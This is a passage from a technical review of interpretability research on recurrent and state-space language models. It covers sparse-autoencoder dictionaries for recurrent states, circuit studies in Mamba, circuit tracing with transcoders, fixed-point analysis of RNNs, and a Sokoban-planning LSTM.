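The failures in the replacement test suggest a problem with the training objective. WriteSAE is trained on states, each a decayed sum of many writes, but in the test it has to imitate a single write. The loss doesn't reward the SAE for separating the latest write from the earlier ones.

| Model | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet (Qwen3.5-0.8B, layers 1, 9 and 17) | 92.4% |
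| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 88.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet (Qwen3.5-4B, layer 12) | 48% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.3% |

In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, Young tested one head at 600 positions, and the atoms did no better than chance, even though this SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the one for the small model (0.0000056 against 0.000022). Young concludes that in larger models, an SAE can reconstruct accurately without its atoms being good replacements.

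Reconstruction error is probably a poor guide to replacement rate, but comparing these two errors isn't strong evidence for that. The error depends on how large the numbers in a head's state are, and it varies about fortyfold between heads in layer 9 of the small model alone. Comparing heads within that layer gives better evidence. Head 4 has the highest error there, yet its replacement rate of 90.8% is almost the same as the 90.1% for the head with the lowest error. The 4B result may also reflect the choice of head. *Who Asks, Who Answers* reports that larger hybrids build a query across several blocks, and a dictionary for a single head would capture only part of such a computation.

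DeltaNet shows the gap more clearly. It uses the delta rule without the gate that fades the state, so old writes last much longer. A few of its atoms matched the model's writes almost perfectly, with a median cosine similarity of 0.997, but replacement still failed. Young attributes this to the state's main direction, which accounts for 98% of its variance and reflects the whole history rather than the latest write. Oversized coefficients could also cause the failure. If an atom points in exactly the right direction but its coefficient is more than twice the size of the write, inserting it damages the state more than deleting the write does. The coefficient could easily be that large because it comes from the accumulated state. Rescaling the atoms to the size of the write would test this.

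The shape of the atoms also matters less than the method's design suggests. Young trained an ordinary SAE on flattened states, took the best rank-one approximation of its reconstruction, and used that as the replacement. In head 4 of the small Qwen model, this did as well as WriteSAE (91.36% against 91.25%). In an earlier run on Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better (82.9% against 76.3%). On RWKV-7, both methods did slightly worse than chance, although the paper concludes that the atoms beat deletion there too.

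Young argues that the rank of a layer's write determines how well the atoms match it, but rank can't be the main explanation. The median similarity was 0.26 for Gated DeltaNet, 0.18 for RWKV-7 and 0.06 for Mamba-2, whose write Young treats as a diagonal matrix. However, *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) and Jiang and colleagues both give Mamba-2's write as an outer product, like Gated DeltaNet's. The similarity also fell to 0.085 in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which has the same write rule as the small Qwen3.5.

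The formula for token scores did not transfer either. Its $R^2$ was −0.07 on Mamba-2 and −0.05 on the 4B Qwen model. The generation edit had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.

### Different atoms in every training run

When Young retrained the SAE from different random seeds, fewer than 1% of the atoms reappeared with cosine similarity above 0.9. The numbers of registers and bundles were fairly stable, but a researcher who labels an atom in one dictionary can't expect to find the same atom in another.

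SAEs trained on residual streams also vary between runs, and recurrent states may make the problem worse because a few directions dominate them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if all the data lie along one direction, infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct them perfectly, and the atoms of one such SAE can be almost perpendicular to those of another.

The same construction works for atoms that are outer products. Suppose every state is a positive multiple of $x y^\top$, where $x$ and $y$ have length one. Take any unit vector $z$ perpendicular to $y$, and use the atoms

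$$x\,(y\cos\theta + z\sin\theta)^\top \quad \text{and} \quad x\,(y\cos\theta - z\sin\theta)^\top .$$

When the atoms are added in equal amounts, their $z$ parts cancel and leave a multiple of $x y^\top$. Another training run could learn a different $z$ and rebuild the states equally well. If the two $z$'s are perpendicular and $\theta$ is 80 degrees, the atoms from the two runs have a cosine similarity of only 0.03. Real states are not this simple, but the example shows that atoms with low reconstruction error are not necessarily the "right" ones.

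### Other dictionaries and a missing control

No other group seems to have published a replication of WriteSAE. The closest alternative is a dictionary that Wang and Reid built from their Jacobian lens. It has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so every direction comes with a label, and the result doesn't depend on a random seed.

Wang and Reid gave Mamba models lists of 80 words. They used the lens to translate the recurrent state into the coordinates of the final residual stream, then approximated the result with a combination of up to 25 vocabulary directions. Near the end of the list, this recovered about 19 of the earlier words across 63 layers in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. Counting only words among the lens's top five predictions gave 7.5 for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2.

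This method finds only features that a single token can name. Finding a feature such as "the user seems to be testing me" would still require a learned dictionary. Wang and Reid also decompose the translated state, not the matrix itself, so their atoms can't replace individual writes. Models also vary a lot in whether they use these directions. When Wang and Reid inserted a word's direction into the state and asked the model to name the word, the hybrid Nemotron-3.5 succeeded in 93 of 99 trials and Mamba-2 in 4 of 99.

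Dictionaries like WriteSAE will need further changes to work with newer recurrent layers. In Kimi Delta Attention, used in the hybrid Kimi-Linear, each coordinate of the key fades at its own rate, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues explain. An edit with $w_i = (1, 1)$ and gates of 0.9 and 0.5 becomes (0.73, 0.13) after three tokens. Its direction changes as well as its size, so a single number $G$ isn't enough to describe the change. Mamba-3 adds two outer products at each step, one for the current token and one for the previous token, so a single rank-one atom generally can't match its whole write.

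Dictionaries of this kind also need an untrained model as a control, as a study of financial data shows. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the hidden states of a small Mamba that reads stock prices. At first, the SAE features identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect F1 score of 1.00. But the model's inputs included three quantities that helped to define those labels, and the model was trained in part to classify the markets. When the researchers removed these and other sources of leakage, the score fell to 0.398. An SAE trained on a Mamba with random weights scored 0.364, and a simple classifier on the raw inputs scored 0.435.

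Young's random atoms come from outside the dictionary, but the model is still trained, so they don't serve the same purpose. Running the replacement test on a Qwen model with random weights would show how much of the 92.4% depends on what the model has learned. This would take little compute, since training one of these dictionaries takes about six hours on a single GPU.

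## Finding circuits in state-space models

To find a circuit, researchers have to work out which layers matter, at which tokens, and what information those layers pass on. In state-space models, they have mainly used activation patching to do this.

### A circuit for completing a sentence with a name

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) published the first circuit study of Mamba, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*. They used a task already studied in transformers. One prompt begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office" and continues "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The right answer is "Lucas", the name that appears only once. They chose mamba-370m, the smallest Mamba model that does this task well (about 96% accuracy). It has 48 layers, numbered from 0.

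They made corrupted prompts by changing one name so that the answer changed too. Then they ran the model on the original prompt and gave one layer, at one token, the input it would have received on the corrupted prompt. The answer shifted most when they did this to layers 0 and 39. Deleting each layer's output in turn identified the same two layers, and about half of the other layers could be removed with little loss of accuracy.

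In another experiment, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso stopped every layer from moving useful information between tokens by replacing its convolution activations with those from the corrupted prompt. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of restored layers, while layer 0 was in only 18% of them. Layer 0 therefore seems mostly to process each token separately, while layer 39 combines information about the names.

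Layer 39 stores each name in its recurrent state one position late. Its short convolution mixes each token with the ones just before it, and patching the separate parts of the convolution showed that it carries each name one position forward. In the example, the layer stores "Isaac" while it processes the comma after "Isaac".

This let Ensign and Garriga-Alonso swap names inside the model. For each name, they averaged the input to layer 39's recurrence at the token after the name. When they subtracted the average for one name and added the average for another, the model preferred the intended answer more than 95% of the time. The averages worked equally well across the first three names in a prompt, but not between those and the two repeated names in the second sentence. Layer 39 must therefore receive some information about whether a name is a repeat. Its convolution reaches back only two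 tokens in practice, so an earlier layer has to supply that information. Layer 15 is an obvious candidate, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not investigate it further.

To find the rest of the circuit, they used *edge attribution patching*. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can patch a single connection between layers. For the connection from layer 15 to layer 39, this means changing layer 39's input to

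$$\text{input}_{39} - \text{output}_{15} + \text{output}_{15}^{\text{corrupted}} .$$

A 48-layer model has 1,225 such connections, counting the token embeddings and the final output as endpoints, and testing each one takes a separate run. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying each change by the gradient of the answer's score. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that gave 85% accuracy. A slower search then also pruned the parts inside each layer, and the resulting circuit scored 88% on new prompts.

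The resulting graph is sparse but doesn't provide a simple explanation. In a version that scores each token position separately, 40 of the 48 layers still receive at least one name directly from the token embeddings. The study also doesn't establish how later layers turn layer 39's output into a name.

### Information stored one token late

Wang and colleagues, who also matched features between Pythia and Mamba, found the same delay in a different task. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace wrote" and later "Ada" again, a language model will tend to continue with "Lovelace". Researchers call this *induction*, and transformers usually do it with two attention heads. One copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Lovelace" also records that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", the other head attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "Lovelace",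 as the prediction.

To find Mamba's version, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which lets a change spread only along chosen connections and holds everything else at its original values. They patched the recurrent states of the 24-layer Mamba-130M just before the repeated token, using 128 random sequences for each of five distances between the repeats. Patching layer 17 lowered the correct token's score by 8 to 10 logits, and patching layer 20 lowered it by 0.7 to 2. Most other layers had little effect.

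They then looked for the token at which layer 17 stores the pair. Patching the input to its recurrence at "Ada" or "Lovelace" would change almost nothing, but patching it at "wrote" would lower the score by 9 to 17 logits. The convolution at "wrote" covers both earlier words, so the layer can store them together there. But the convolution at "Lovelace" also covers both words, so the layer could just as well store the pair there. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ensign and Garriga-Alonso know why it uses the later token.

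The delay can mislead a researcher who assumes that a layer stores a word while processing it. Patching the recurrence at that word would have no effect, so the researcher could conclude that the layer does not use the word.

### Different mechanisms for the same recall task

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers share an induction algorithm. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked for differences by training small models of seven architectures on the same recall task. The input is a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, and the correct output is that key's value, 3. Each test used 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols.

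Arora and colleagues corrupted the relevant key and then restored the original activation at one position in the input to the models' second layer. If restoring it at the value brings back the correct answer, the first layer has already attached the key to its value, as in induction. If it works at the final query, the first layer has already retrieved the answer by itself. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for the largest models they trained:

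| Architecture | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, works like the transformer. Mamba and DeltaNet do everything in one layer.

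This difference is less clear inside the layer. Mamba failed to learn the task when Arora and colleagues removed its short convolution or made it only one token wide. The first layer's convolution matters because it carries the key forward to the *next key*, as patching its output showed in nine of the ten Mamba models with more than negligible scores. In the example, information about C and 3 comes together at F, one token after the value. Wang and colleagues found the same late storage in a pretrained model. Mamba still attaches each key to its value before retrieving the value, but both steps happen within one layer. Patching between layers therefore can't detect the first step, so a researcher's conclusion about whether Mamba "does induction" depends on where they patch.

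Arora and colleagues also designed a harder task, with strings generated by a grammar. Related symbols can be different distances apart, as in "John had chicken" and "John decided to have chicken", so storing neighbours together is not enough. Mamba did best on this task, again in one layer. Without its convolution it still gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, and restoring the activation at the value now recovered the answer, which points to two-layer induction. The same architecture can therefore reach similar scores by different routes, so you couldn't tell from a benchmark score which one a model had learned. These are tiny models trained on a single task, so a large language model might use both routes.

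### Locating and editing facts

For a model that has learned from ordinary text, one can ask where it recalls a fact. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, studied this in the 2.8-billion-parameter version of the original Mamba and in a Pythia transformer of the same size. They ran prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", replaced the subject with Pelé, and then restored one activation from the original run. Their measure is the share of the lost probability that comes back,

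$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

If the probability of "basketball" falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and the patch brings it back to 0.45, the effect is 0.5.

Across 400 facts, two places stood out in both architectures: the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from reading text in order, because a model can't recognise the subject until its name is complete.

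The components behind the pattern are harder to separate in Mamba than in Pythia. In Pythia, the MLPs act mainly at the subject and attention acts mainly at the end of the prompt. The output of Mamba's recurrence behaves like attention, but no component of Mamba acts only at the subject.

Sharma and colleagues also edited facts with ROME, a method developed for the MLPs of transformers. It treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k$ is the vector that enters the matrix at the end of the subject, and gradient descent finds a value $v$ that would produce the new answer. In its simplest form, the method then adds

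$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

to the weights, so that $(W + \Delta)k = v$. This is the same correction that DeltaNet makes to its state at every token, applied once to the weights. A good edit makes the new answer more likely than the old one, also works for paraphrases of the prompt, and leaves similar subjects alone.

Across 2,000 test facts, ROME edits worked in each of the three matrices tested in a Mamba block, over a range of early and middle layers. Edits to the output matrix worked best overall. A successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores a fact, since the same fact can't be stored mainly in all three matrices. Earlier work on transformers found that the places identified by patching are often not the best places to edit.

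Attention knock-out, a method for transformers, did not transfer to Mamba. In a transformer, a researcher sets the attention from one token to another to zero and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. The hidden attention formula suggests that the equivalent in Mamba is to subtract one token's contribution from the recurrence at a later token. When Sharma and colleagues tried this, Mamba could often still use the removed token, because the convolution had already copied its information into the next three tokens. The SiLU function after the convolution prevents an exact subtraction of those copies.

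Replacing a token's input to the convolution with an average hides that token from all later positions in that layer. Hiding the subject at layers 43–48 reduced the probability of the right answer, so those layers seem to pass information about the subject to later tokens. But the method can't show which later token uses that information.

### Whether a circuit is the only one

All of these studies look for the components with the largest effects or the strongest responses. Jiang and Zhang (2026) tested whether such a search has a unique answer in Mamba in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*. Their example is the *state sink*, which resembles the attention sink in transformers, where many heads put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is.

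The state sink concerns the step size $\Delta_t$, a number that Mamba computes from the current token. It sets both how much of the state survives and how strongly the layer writes:

$$A_t = e^{-a\Delta_t}, \qquad B_t = \Delta_t\, b_t ,$$

where $a$ is a learned positive number and $b_t$ also depends on the token. With $a = 1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and a step size of 3 keeps 5%. In some parts of the network, the step size is unusually large at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that starts a text. Those parts largely clear their memory there and write something new.

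In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head share one step size. Jiang and Zhang classed a head as a specialist if its step size rose clearly at the start marker but not at the other kinds of boundary token. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, 254 heads qualified, about 5% of the total. They then chose 254 heads using a measure based on the highest activations instead, and only 13 were in both sets.

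For each set, they removed the heads' outputs and measured how much the next-token loss rose, compared with removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the difference in nats, for predictions just after the start marker and for predictions of line breaks. The last two columns leave out the heads that the two sets share:

| Model and prediction | Specialists | Highest activations | Specialists, unshared | Highest activations, unshared |
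|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Removing either full set does more damage than removing random heads. Jiang and Zhang conclude that each measure finds *a* circuit rather than *the* circuit, but the two measures have more likely found parts of one larger circuit, because removing either set does considerable harm. If the model had two alternative circuits for the same job, removing one should do little harm, because the other would still be there. In three of the four rows, only one measure's unshared heads do more damage than random heads. Still, a researcher who used just one measure would have missed important heads.

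The specialists' step sizes were useful for finding important heads, but they do not explain why these heads matter. When Jiang and Zhang removed the token-dependent part of the step size, or replaced it with a typical value, the loss changed by at most 0.16 nats. Removing the heads' outputs changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, so the heads' importance comes from something else they compute.

The specialists matter for retrieval as well as boundaries. Without them, the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 failed all 30 trials of finding a fact planted in a 1,024-token text, while the intact model failed none. Removing the same number of other heads with large step sizes did no harm. Jiang and Zhang report that the specialists line up with the causal effects more cleanly in the original Mamba, where each channel has its own step size. But removing the control set there also reduced retrieval to zero, so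 the specialists aren't the only important channels for this task in that model either.

Jiang and Zhang recommend finding the circuit again with a different kind of measure and then removing the components that only one of the two measures found. The evidence for layer 39 in the name task partly meets this standard, since three kinds of intervention pointed to it, but all three used a few similar sentence templates. They also suggest rechecking Sharma and colleagues' results because of the shared step sizes, but that study used the original Mamba, which doesn't share them.

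### How circuit tracing works

Patching shows that a layer or head matters, but usually not which features it passes on. Circuit tracing builds a graph of features for a single prompt. This is difficult because a transformer's MLPs, attention and normalisation are all nonlinear, so one feature's influence on another depends on everything else that is active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) removes these nonlinearities one by one.

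They begin with the MLPs, which they replace with *transcoders*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its own input, it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In their cross-layer version, the features at layer $\ell$ are $a^\ell = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell)$, where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, and the predicted output of the MLP at that layer is

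$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

One feature can therefore contribute to the outputs of many later MLPs, so the graph is smaller than if every layer needed its own copy of the feature.

The transcoders are not accurate enough to replace the MLPs by themselves. When transcoders replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had chosen prompts where the original was right but not very confident, so the rate would be higher on easy text. For the prompt they want to explain, they add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The graph includes these error terms, but nobody can say what they mean.

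Next they freeze attention and normalisation by recording the attention weights and the numbers by which normalisation divides, then keeping them fixed. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already treated normalisation as a constant in this way. The substitute model now reproduces the original's output exactly on this prompt, and the input to each feature is a linear function of the earlier features.

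The influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the frozen paths from one to the other. Suppose $s$ has activation 2 and writes the vector (1, 0), an attention head copies half of this to a later token, and $t$ takes the dot product of what arrives with (3, 1). Then $w_{s \to t} = 1.5$ and the influence is 3. If the other influences on $t$ add up to −1, the total input to $t$ is 2.

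A graph can have millions of these influences even for a short prompt. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and typically loses 20% of the explained behaviour. The error terms guarantee that the graph's output matches the original model's, so a match isn't evidence that the graph is correct. The researcher has to change features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found that they mostly did.

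In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows a path from each of the last three words of the name to features for that word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues think it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show because attention is frozen.

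Other researchers have since applied the method to more transformers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses it on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, where computing a graph takes a few seconds to two minutes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to the image generator FLUX.1. These papers show that the method works on new kinds of data, but they don't test it on new kinds of layer.

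### What a researcher would have to freeze in a recurrent layer

No published work seems to apply circuit tracing to a hybrid model or a large Mamba. What follows is reasoning from the layers' equations.

In a Mamba layer, the output at token $t$ is

$$o_t = W_o\, G_t \sum_{i \le t} \Lambda_{t,i}\, U_i \sum_{j=i-3}^{i} K_{i-j}\, W_a\, x_j ,$$

leaving out constant terms. Here $x_j$ is the normalised residual stream at token $j$, $K$ holds the weights of the convolution, $U_i$ the sigmoid values inside SiLU, $\Lambda_{t,i}$ the hidden attention weights and $G_t$ the output gate. $W_a$, $K$ and $W_o$ are fixed after training. A researcher would have to freeze normalisation, $U$, $\Lambda$ and $G$ at their values for the prompt, which makes the output linear in $x$. These are the same quantities that Zimerman and colleagues combined in their corrected attention matrices. The inner sum also takes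 care of late storage, because it traces a name back to its own token even if the layer stores it one token later.

For Gated DeltaNet, the researcher would freeze the gates, keys and queries and trace only the values. The keys need freezing because they determine both what the delta rule erases and where it writes.

A pure Mamba model has no separate MLPs, so freezing everything in the equation at every layer would make the whole network linear in the token embeddings. The graph would then run straight from the words to the answer, with no features in between unless something like a transcoder supplied them. Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 should be easier in this respect because they have an MLP after every recurrent or attention layer. Transcoders could replace the MLPs as usual, while the frozen recurrent layers would only move information between tokens.

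With frozen gates, a graph could show that the right entry in Yarden and colleagues' phone-book task had little influence, but not why the gates gave it so little weight. A researcher may be able to find out by adding Mamba's step size to the graph as another node and tracing which features raised or lowered it. Before a final nonlinear function, the step size is a linear function of the recurrence's input at a single token. An attention score is harder to break down because it multiplies vectors from two tokens. The match between what a Mamba layer writes and what it later reads is hard to break down for the same reason.

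### A first attempt on a small Mamba

The blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* describes circuit tracing on a four-layer Mamba trained on simple children's stories. Its author trained a transcoder to replace each whole Mamba block and used the hidden attention weights to follow information between tokens.

The example concerns a layer 1 feature for food and hunger. After "I'm so", the model predicts a word like "excited", but if an earlier sentence mentions eating toast for breakfast, the feature becomes active and the model predicts "hungry". The trace leads from this feature through one channel of layer 0 back to the word "eat". Artificially activating the feature after "I'm so" also makes "hungry" the top prediction. This confirms the feature's effect, but confirming the path from "eat" would require another test, such as patching that channel.

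Three parts of the method would need work before anyone used it on a larger model. One is the transcoders' input. Each transcoder receives only the current token's residual stream, while the block it replaces also uses its memory of earlier tokens. The transcoder therefore can't reproduce anything the block retrieves from memory at that step, unless the residual stream already contains it.

The method also treats the convolution as rescaling each token. This is a poor approximation for the circuits that Wang, Ensign, Arora and their colleagues found, where the convolution moves the important information to another token. A trace of the name task would probably lead to the comma after "Isaac".

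Finally, the formula in the post multiplies each token's contribution by that token's own gate $A_s$, although only the gates of later tokens can shrink it. If a token's gate is 0.05, its contribution comes out twenty times too small. A large step size produces both a strong write and a low gate, so the error is worst for the tokens that matter most. The error may be only in the write-up and not in the code.

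## Recurrent networks with nonlinear memory

A researcher can make a state-space layer linear for one text by fixing its gates. This doesn't work for LSTMs and GRUs, the older recurrent networks, because their memory also passes through a nonlinear function at every step. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) updates its state by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tanh\big(W x_t + U (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b\big),$$

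where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number, and $z_t$ and $r_t$ are gates that depend on both the input and the previous state. Even if a researcher fixes both gates, the old state is still inside the tanh. An LSTM works similarly but carries two vectors from step to step.

The weights are also the same at every step. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) matches each time step of a recurrent network to one layer of a deep network. A one-layer GRU that reads 500 tokens then looks like a 500-layer network with identical weights in every layer. In a 48-layer Mamba, researchers could say that layer 39 combines the names in a sentence, but a GRU has no weights specific to step 39. Only the input and the state differ between steps. An explanation therefore has to describe the path the state takes through *state space* (the set of all values it could take) and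 what moves it along that path. The same is true of spiking networks, whose voltages carry over from one step to the next.

### Automata and single cells

The oldest method models a recurrent network's decisions as a *finite automaton*, which has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. In papers from 1992 and 1996, Giles, Omlin and colleagues sorted a network's states into groups to build such a model, as Barez and colleagues recount.

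Suppose a network reads bits and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd. If its states form two clusters, and a 1 always moves the network to the other cluster while a 0 never does, then a two-row table describes everything it does. But the table for a network that counts to 1,000 needs 1,000 rows, and clusters that are too coarse can merge states that lead to different outputs later.

In 2015, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues studied single memory cells in LSTMs that predict text one character at a time. A few cells had an obvious meaning, such as one that was active inside quotation marks. Like looking at single neurons in a transformer, looking at cells one by one misses any property spread over many of them.

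### Fixed points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied the state as a whole. If the input stays constant, the network's update is a function $f$ of the state alone, and one step changes the state by $F(h) = f(h) - h$. A state where $F(h) = 0$ is a *fixed point*, where the network stays once it arrives. Close to a fixed point, even a nonlinear network behaves almost linearly. The procedure has four steps:

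1. Record states while the network performs its task, and use them as starting points.
2. From each starting point, search for a state that minimises $q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h) \rVert^2$. This is zero only at a fixed point. A minimum slightly above zero is a *slow point*, where the state barely moves.
3. At each point found, compute the matrix $J$ of derivatives of $f$. A small deviation $\delta$ from the point becomes about $J\delta$ after one step.
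4. Read the eigenvalues of $J$. A deviation along an eigenvector shrinks if the eigenvalue's size is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

(Sussillo and Barak used continuous time, where the boundary between stable and unstable directions is an eigenvalue with a real part of zero.) Running the network would find only the stable fixed points, but minimising $q$ also finds *saddles*, which are stable in some directions and unstable in others.

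The network $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ has a single number as its state. With no input, its fixed points are the solutions of $h = \tanh(2h)$, which are 0, 0.96 and −0.96. The derivative at a fixed point is $2(1 - h^2)$. At 0 this equals 2, so a deviation of 0.01 grows to 0.02 and then 0.04. At 0.96 and −0.96 it is 0.17, so a small deviation shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. The network can therefore store one bit as one of two stable values, with 0 as the boundary between them. If the state is 0.96, an input of −1 lowers it to 0.72, after which it recovers to 0.90 and then approaches 0.96 again. An input of −3 instead moves it past the boundary to −0.80, and it settles at −0.96. A linear update with a gate of 0.9 can't hold a bit this way, because every state fades to zero without input.

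Sussillo and Barak applied the procedure to a 1,000-unit network that stores three bits, each of which a short pulse can set to +1 or −1. Starting from 600 recorded states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. As they gradually increased the size of a pulse, the state came closer to a saddle and then switched to the new memory, so this saddle works like the 0 in the example above. The other two fixed points had no obvious use.

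The method can also help when the state never comes near a fixed point. In a network that generates sine waves, the state circled a fixed point at a distance for each wave, and the eigenvalues at that point still predicted the wave's frequency well.

Fixed-point analysis is harder to apply to language. A fixed point exists only for a particular constant input, but a language model's input changes with every token, so the state may have no time to settle. The method seems to suit text classification better. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes earlier studies in which trained classifiers often had simple, low-dimensional representations organised around stable states. Researchers still use linearisation; *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), for instance, combines it with an analysis of single neurons.

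### Adding numbers on a circle

On small enough tasks, a researcher can describe most of what a recurrent network computes. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a 256-unit tanh network to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network learned to solve the rest.

Earlier work had found that a small transformer solves this task by turning numbers into angles, and Rangamani found the same strategy here. Place the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going all the way round the circle subtracts 113 automatically. In terms of sines and cosines,

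$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a \cos\omega b - \sin\omega a \sin\omega b .$$

The network used six values of $k$, which dominated its input vectors, states and output weights. A sine and a cosine for each of these frequencies need 12 dimensions. Rangamani could cut three of the four weight matrices to 12 components without losing any accuracy, but the matrix that connects one state to the next needed 32.

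Removing any one frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. When Rangamani removed them cumulatively, accuracy was still 100% after two, but it fell to 87.3% after three, 28.3% after four and chance after all six. A researcher who tested the frequencies only one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered.

Rangamani goes a little too far in calling this a complete description of how the network solves the task. The final state contains the sine and cosine of the sum, with errors below 2%. But the formula multiplies cosines and sines, while the network has only a tanh of a weighted sum, and the study doesn't show how the tanh produces these products. The network also takes only three steps, so the result shows little about long memories. It may not extend to language either, because Fu and colleagues' last-digit probes failed on the LSTM they trained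 on ordinary text, whether it had 4 layers or 12.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two studies examined a network with 1.29 million parameters that learned the game by reinforcement learning. It has three LSTM layers and applies all of them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 hidden-state numbers for every square of the board. The layers are convolutional, so they update each square's numbers from the neighbouring squares, with the same weights everywhere.

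Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained linear probes on the state at each square to predict the direction in which a box will next leave that square. The probes predicted box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. To test whether the network uses this information, they made the smallest edit that raises a probe's score to a chosen value $\alpha$,

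$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)\, \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2},$$

where $p$ is the probe's direction. The network then followed the edited plan in 49% of cases. If they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the rate was 82.5%. A similar probe for the player's own moves also predicted fairly well, but editing along it worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the more generous count.

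The represented plan became longer and more accurate when the network had more steps before it had to act. Six extra steps at the start of a level increased the success rate by 4.7%. The network also learned to gain such steps by sometimes moving the player in circles before pushing a box. Its plan changes 60% faster during these moves than at other times.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the plan can be read without probes. They inspected all 96 channels, 32 from each layer, and labelled 59 as *path channels*. In most of these, a high value at a square means that a box or the player will leave it in a particular direction. Erasing the path channels' memory of the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the box channels redirected the network in 86.3% of cases, slightly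 more often than edits using the earlier probes. Editing the player's channels worked in 53.2% of cases, a much larger improvement over the probes.

The weights between these channels show how the network builds the plan. Some copy activity in a "right" channel one square further right, starting from a box. Others extend a path backwards from a target. Each application of these weights lengthens the plan from both ends. Where a path runs into a wall, the channel's value becomes negative, and the same weights carry the negative value back along the path. This deletes the last few moves and lets another route emerge.

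Based on this explanation, the researchers made the network's path-extending weights 1.4 times as large. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but with this change it solved a 40-by-40 level.

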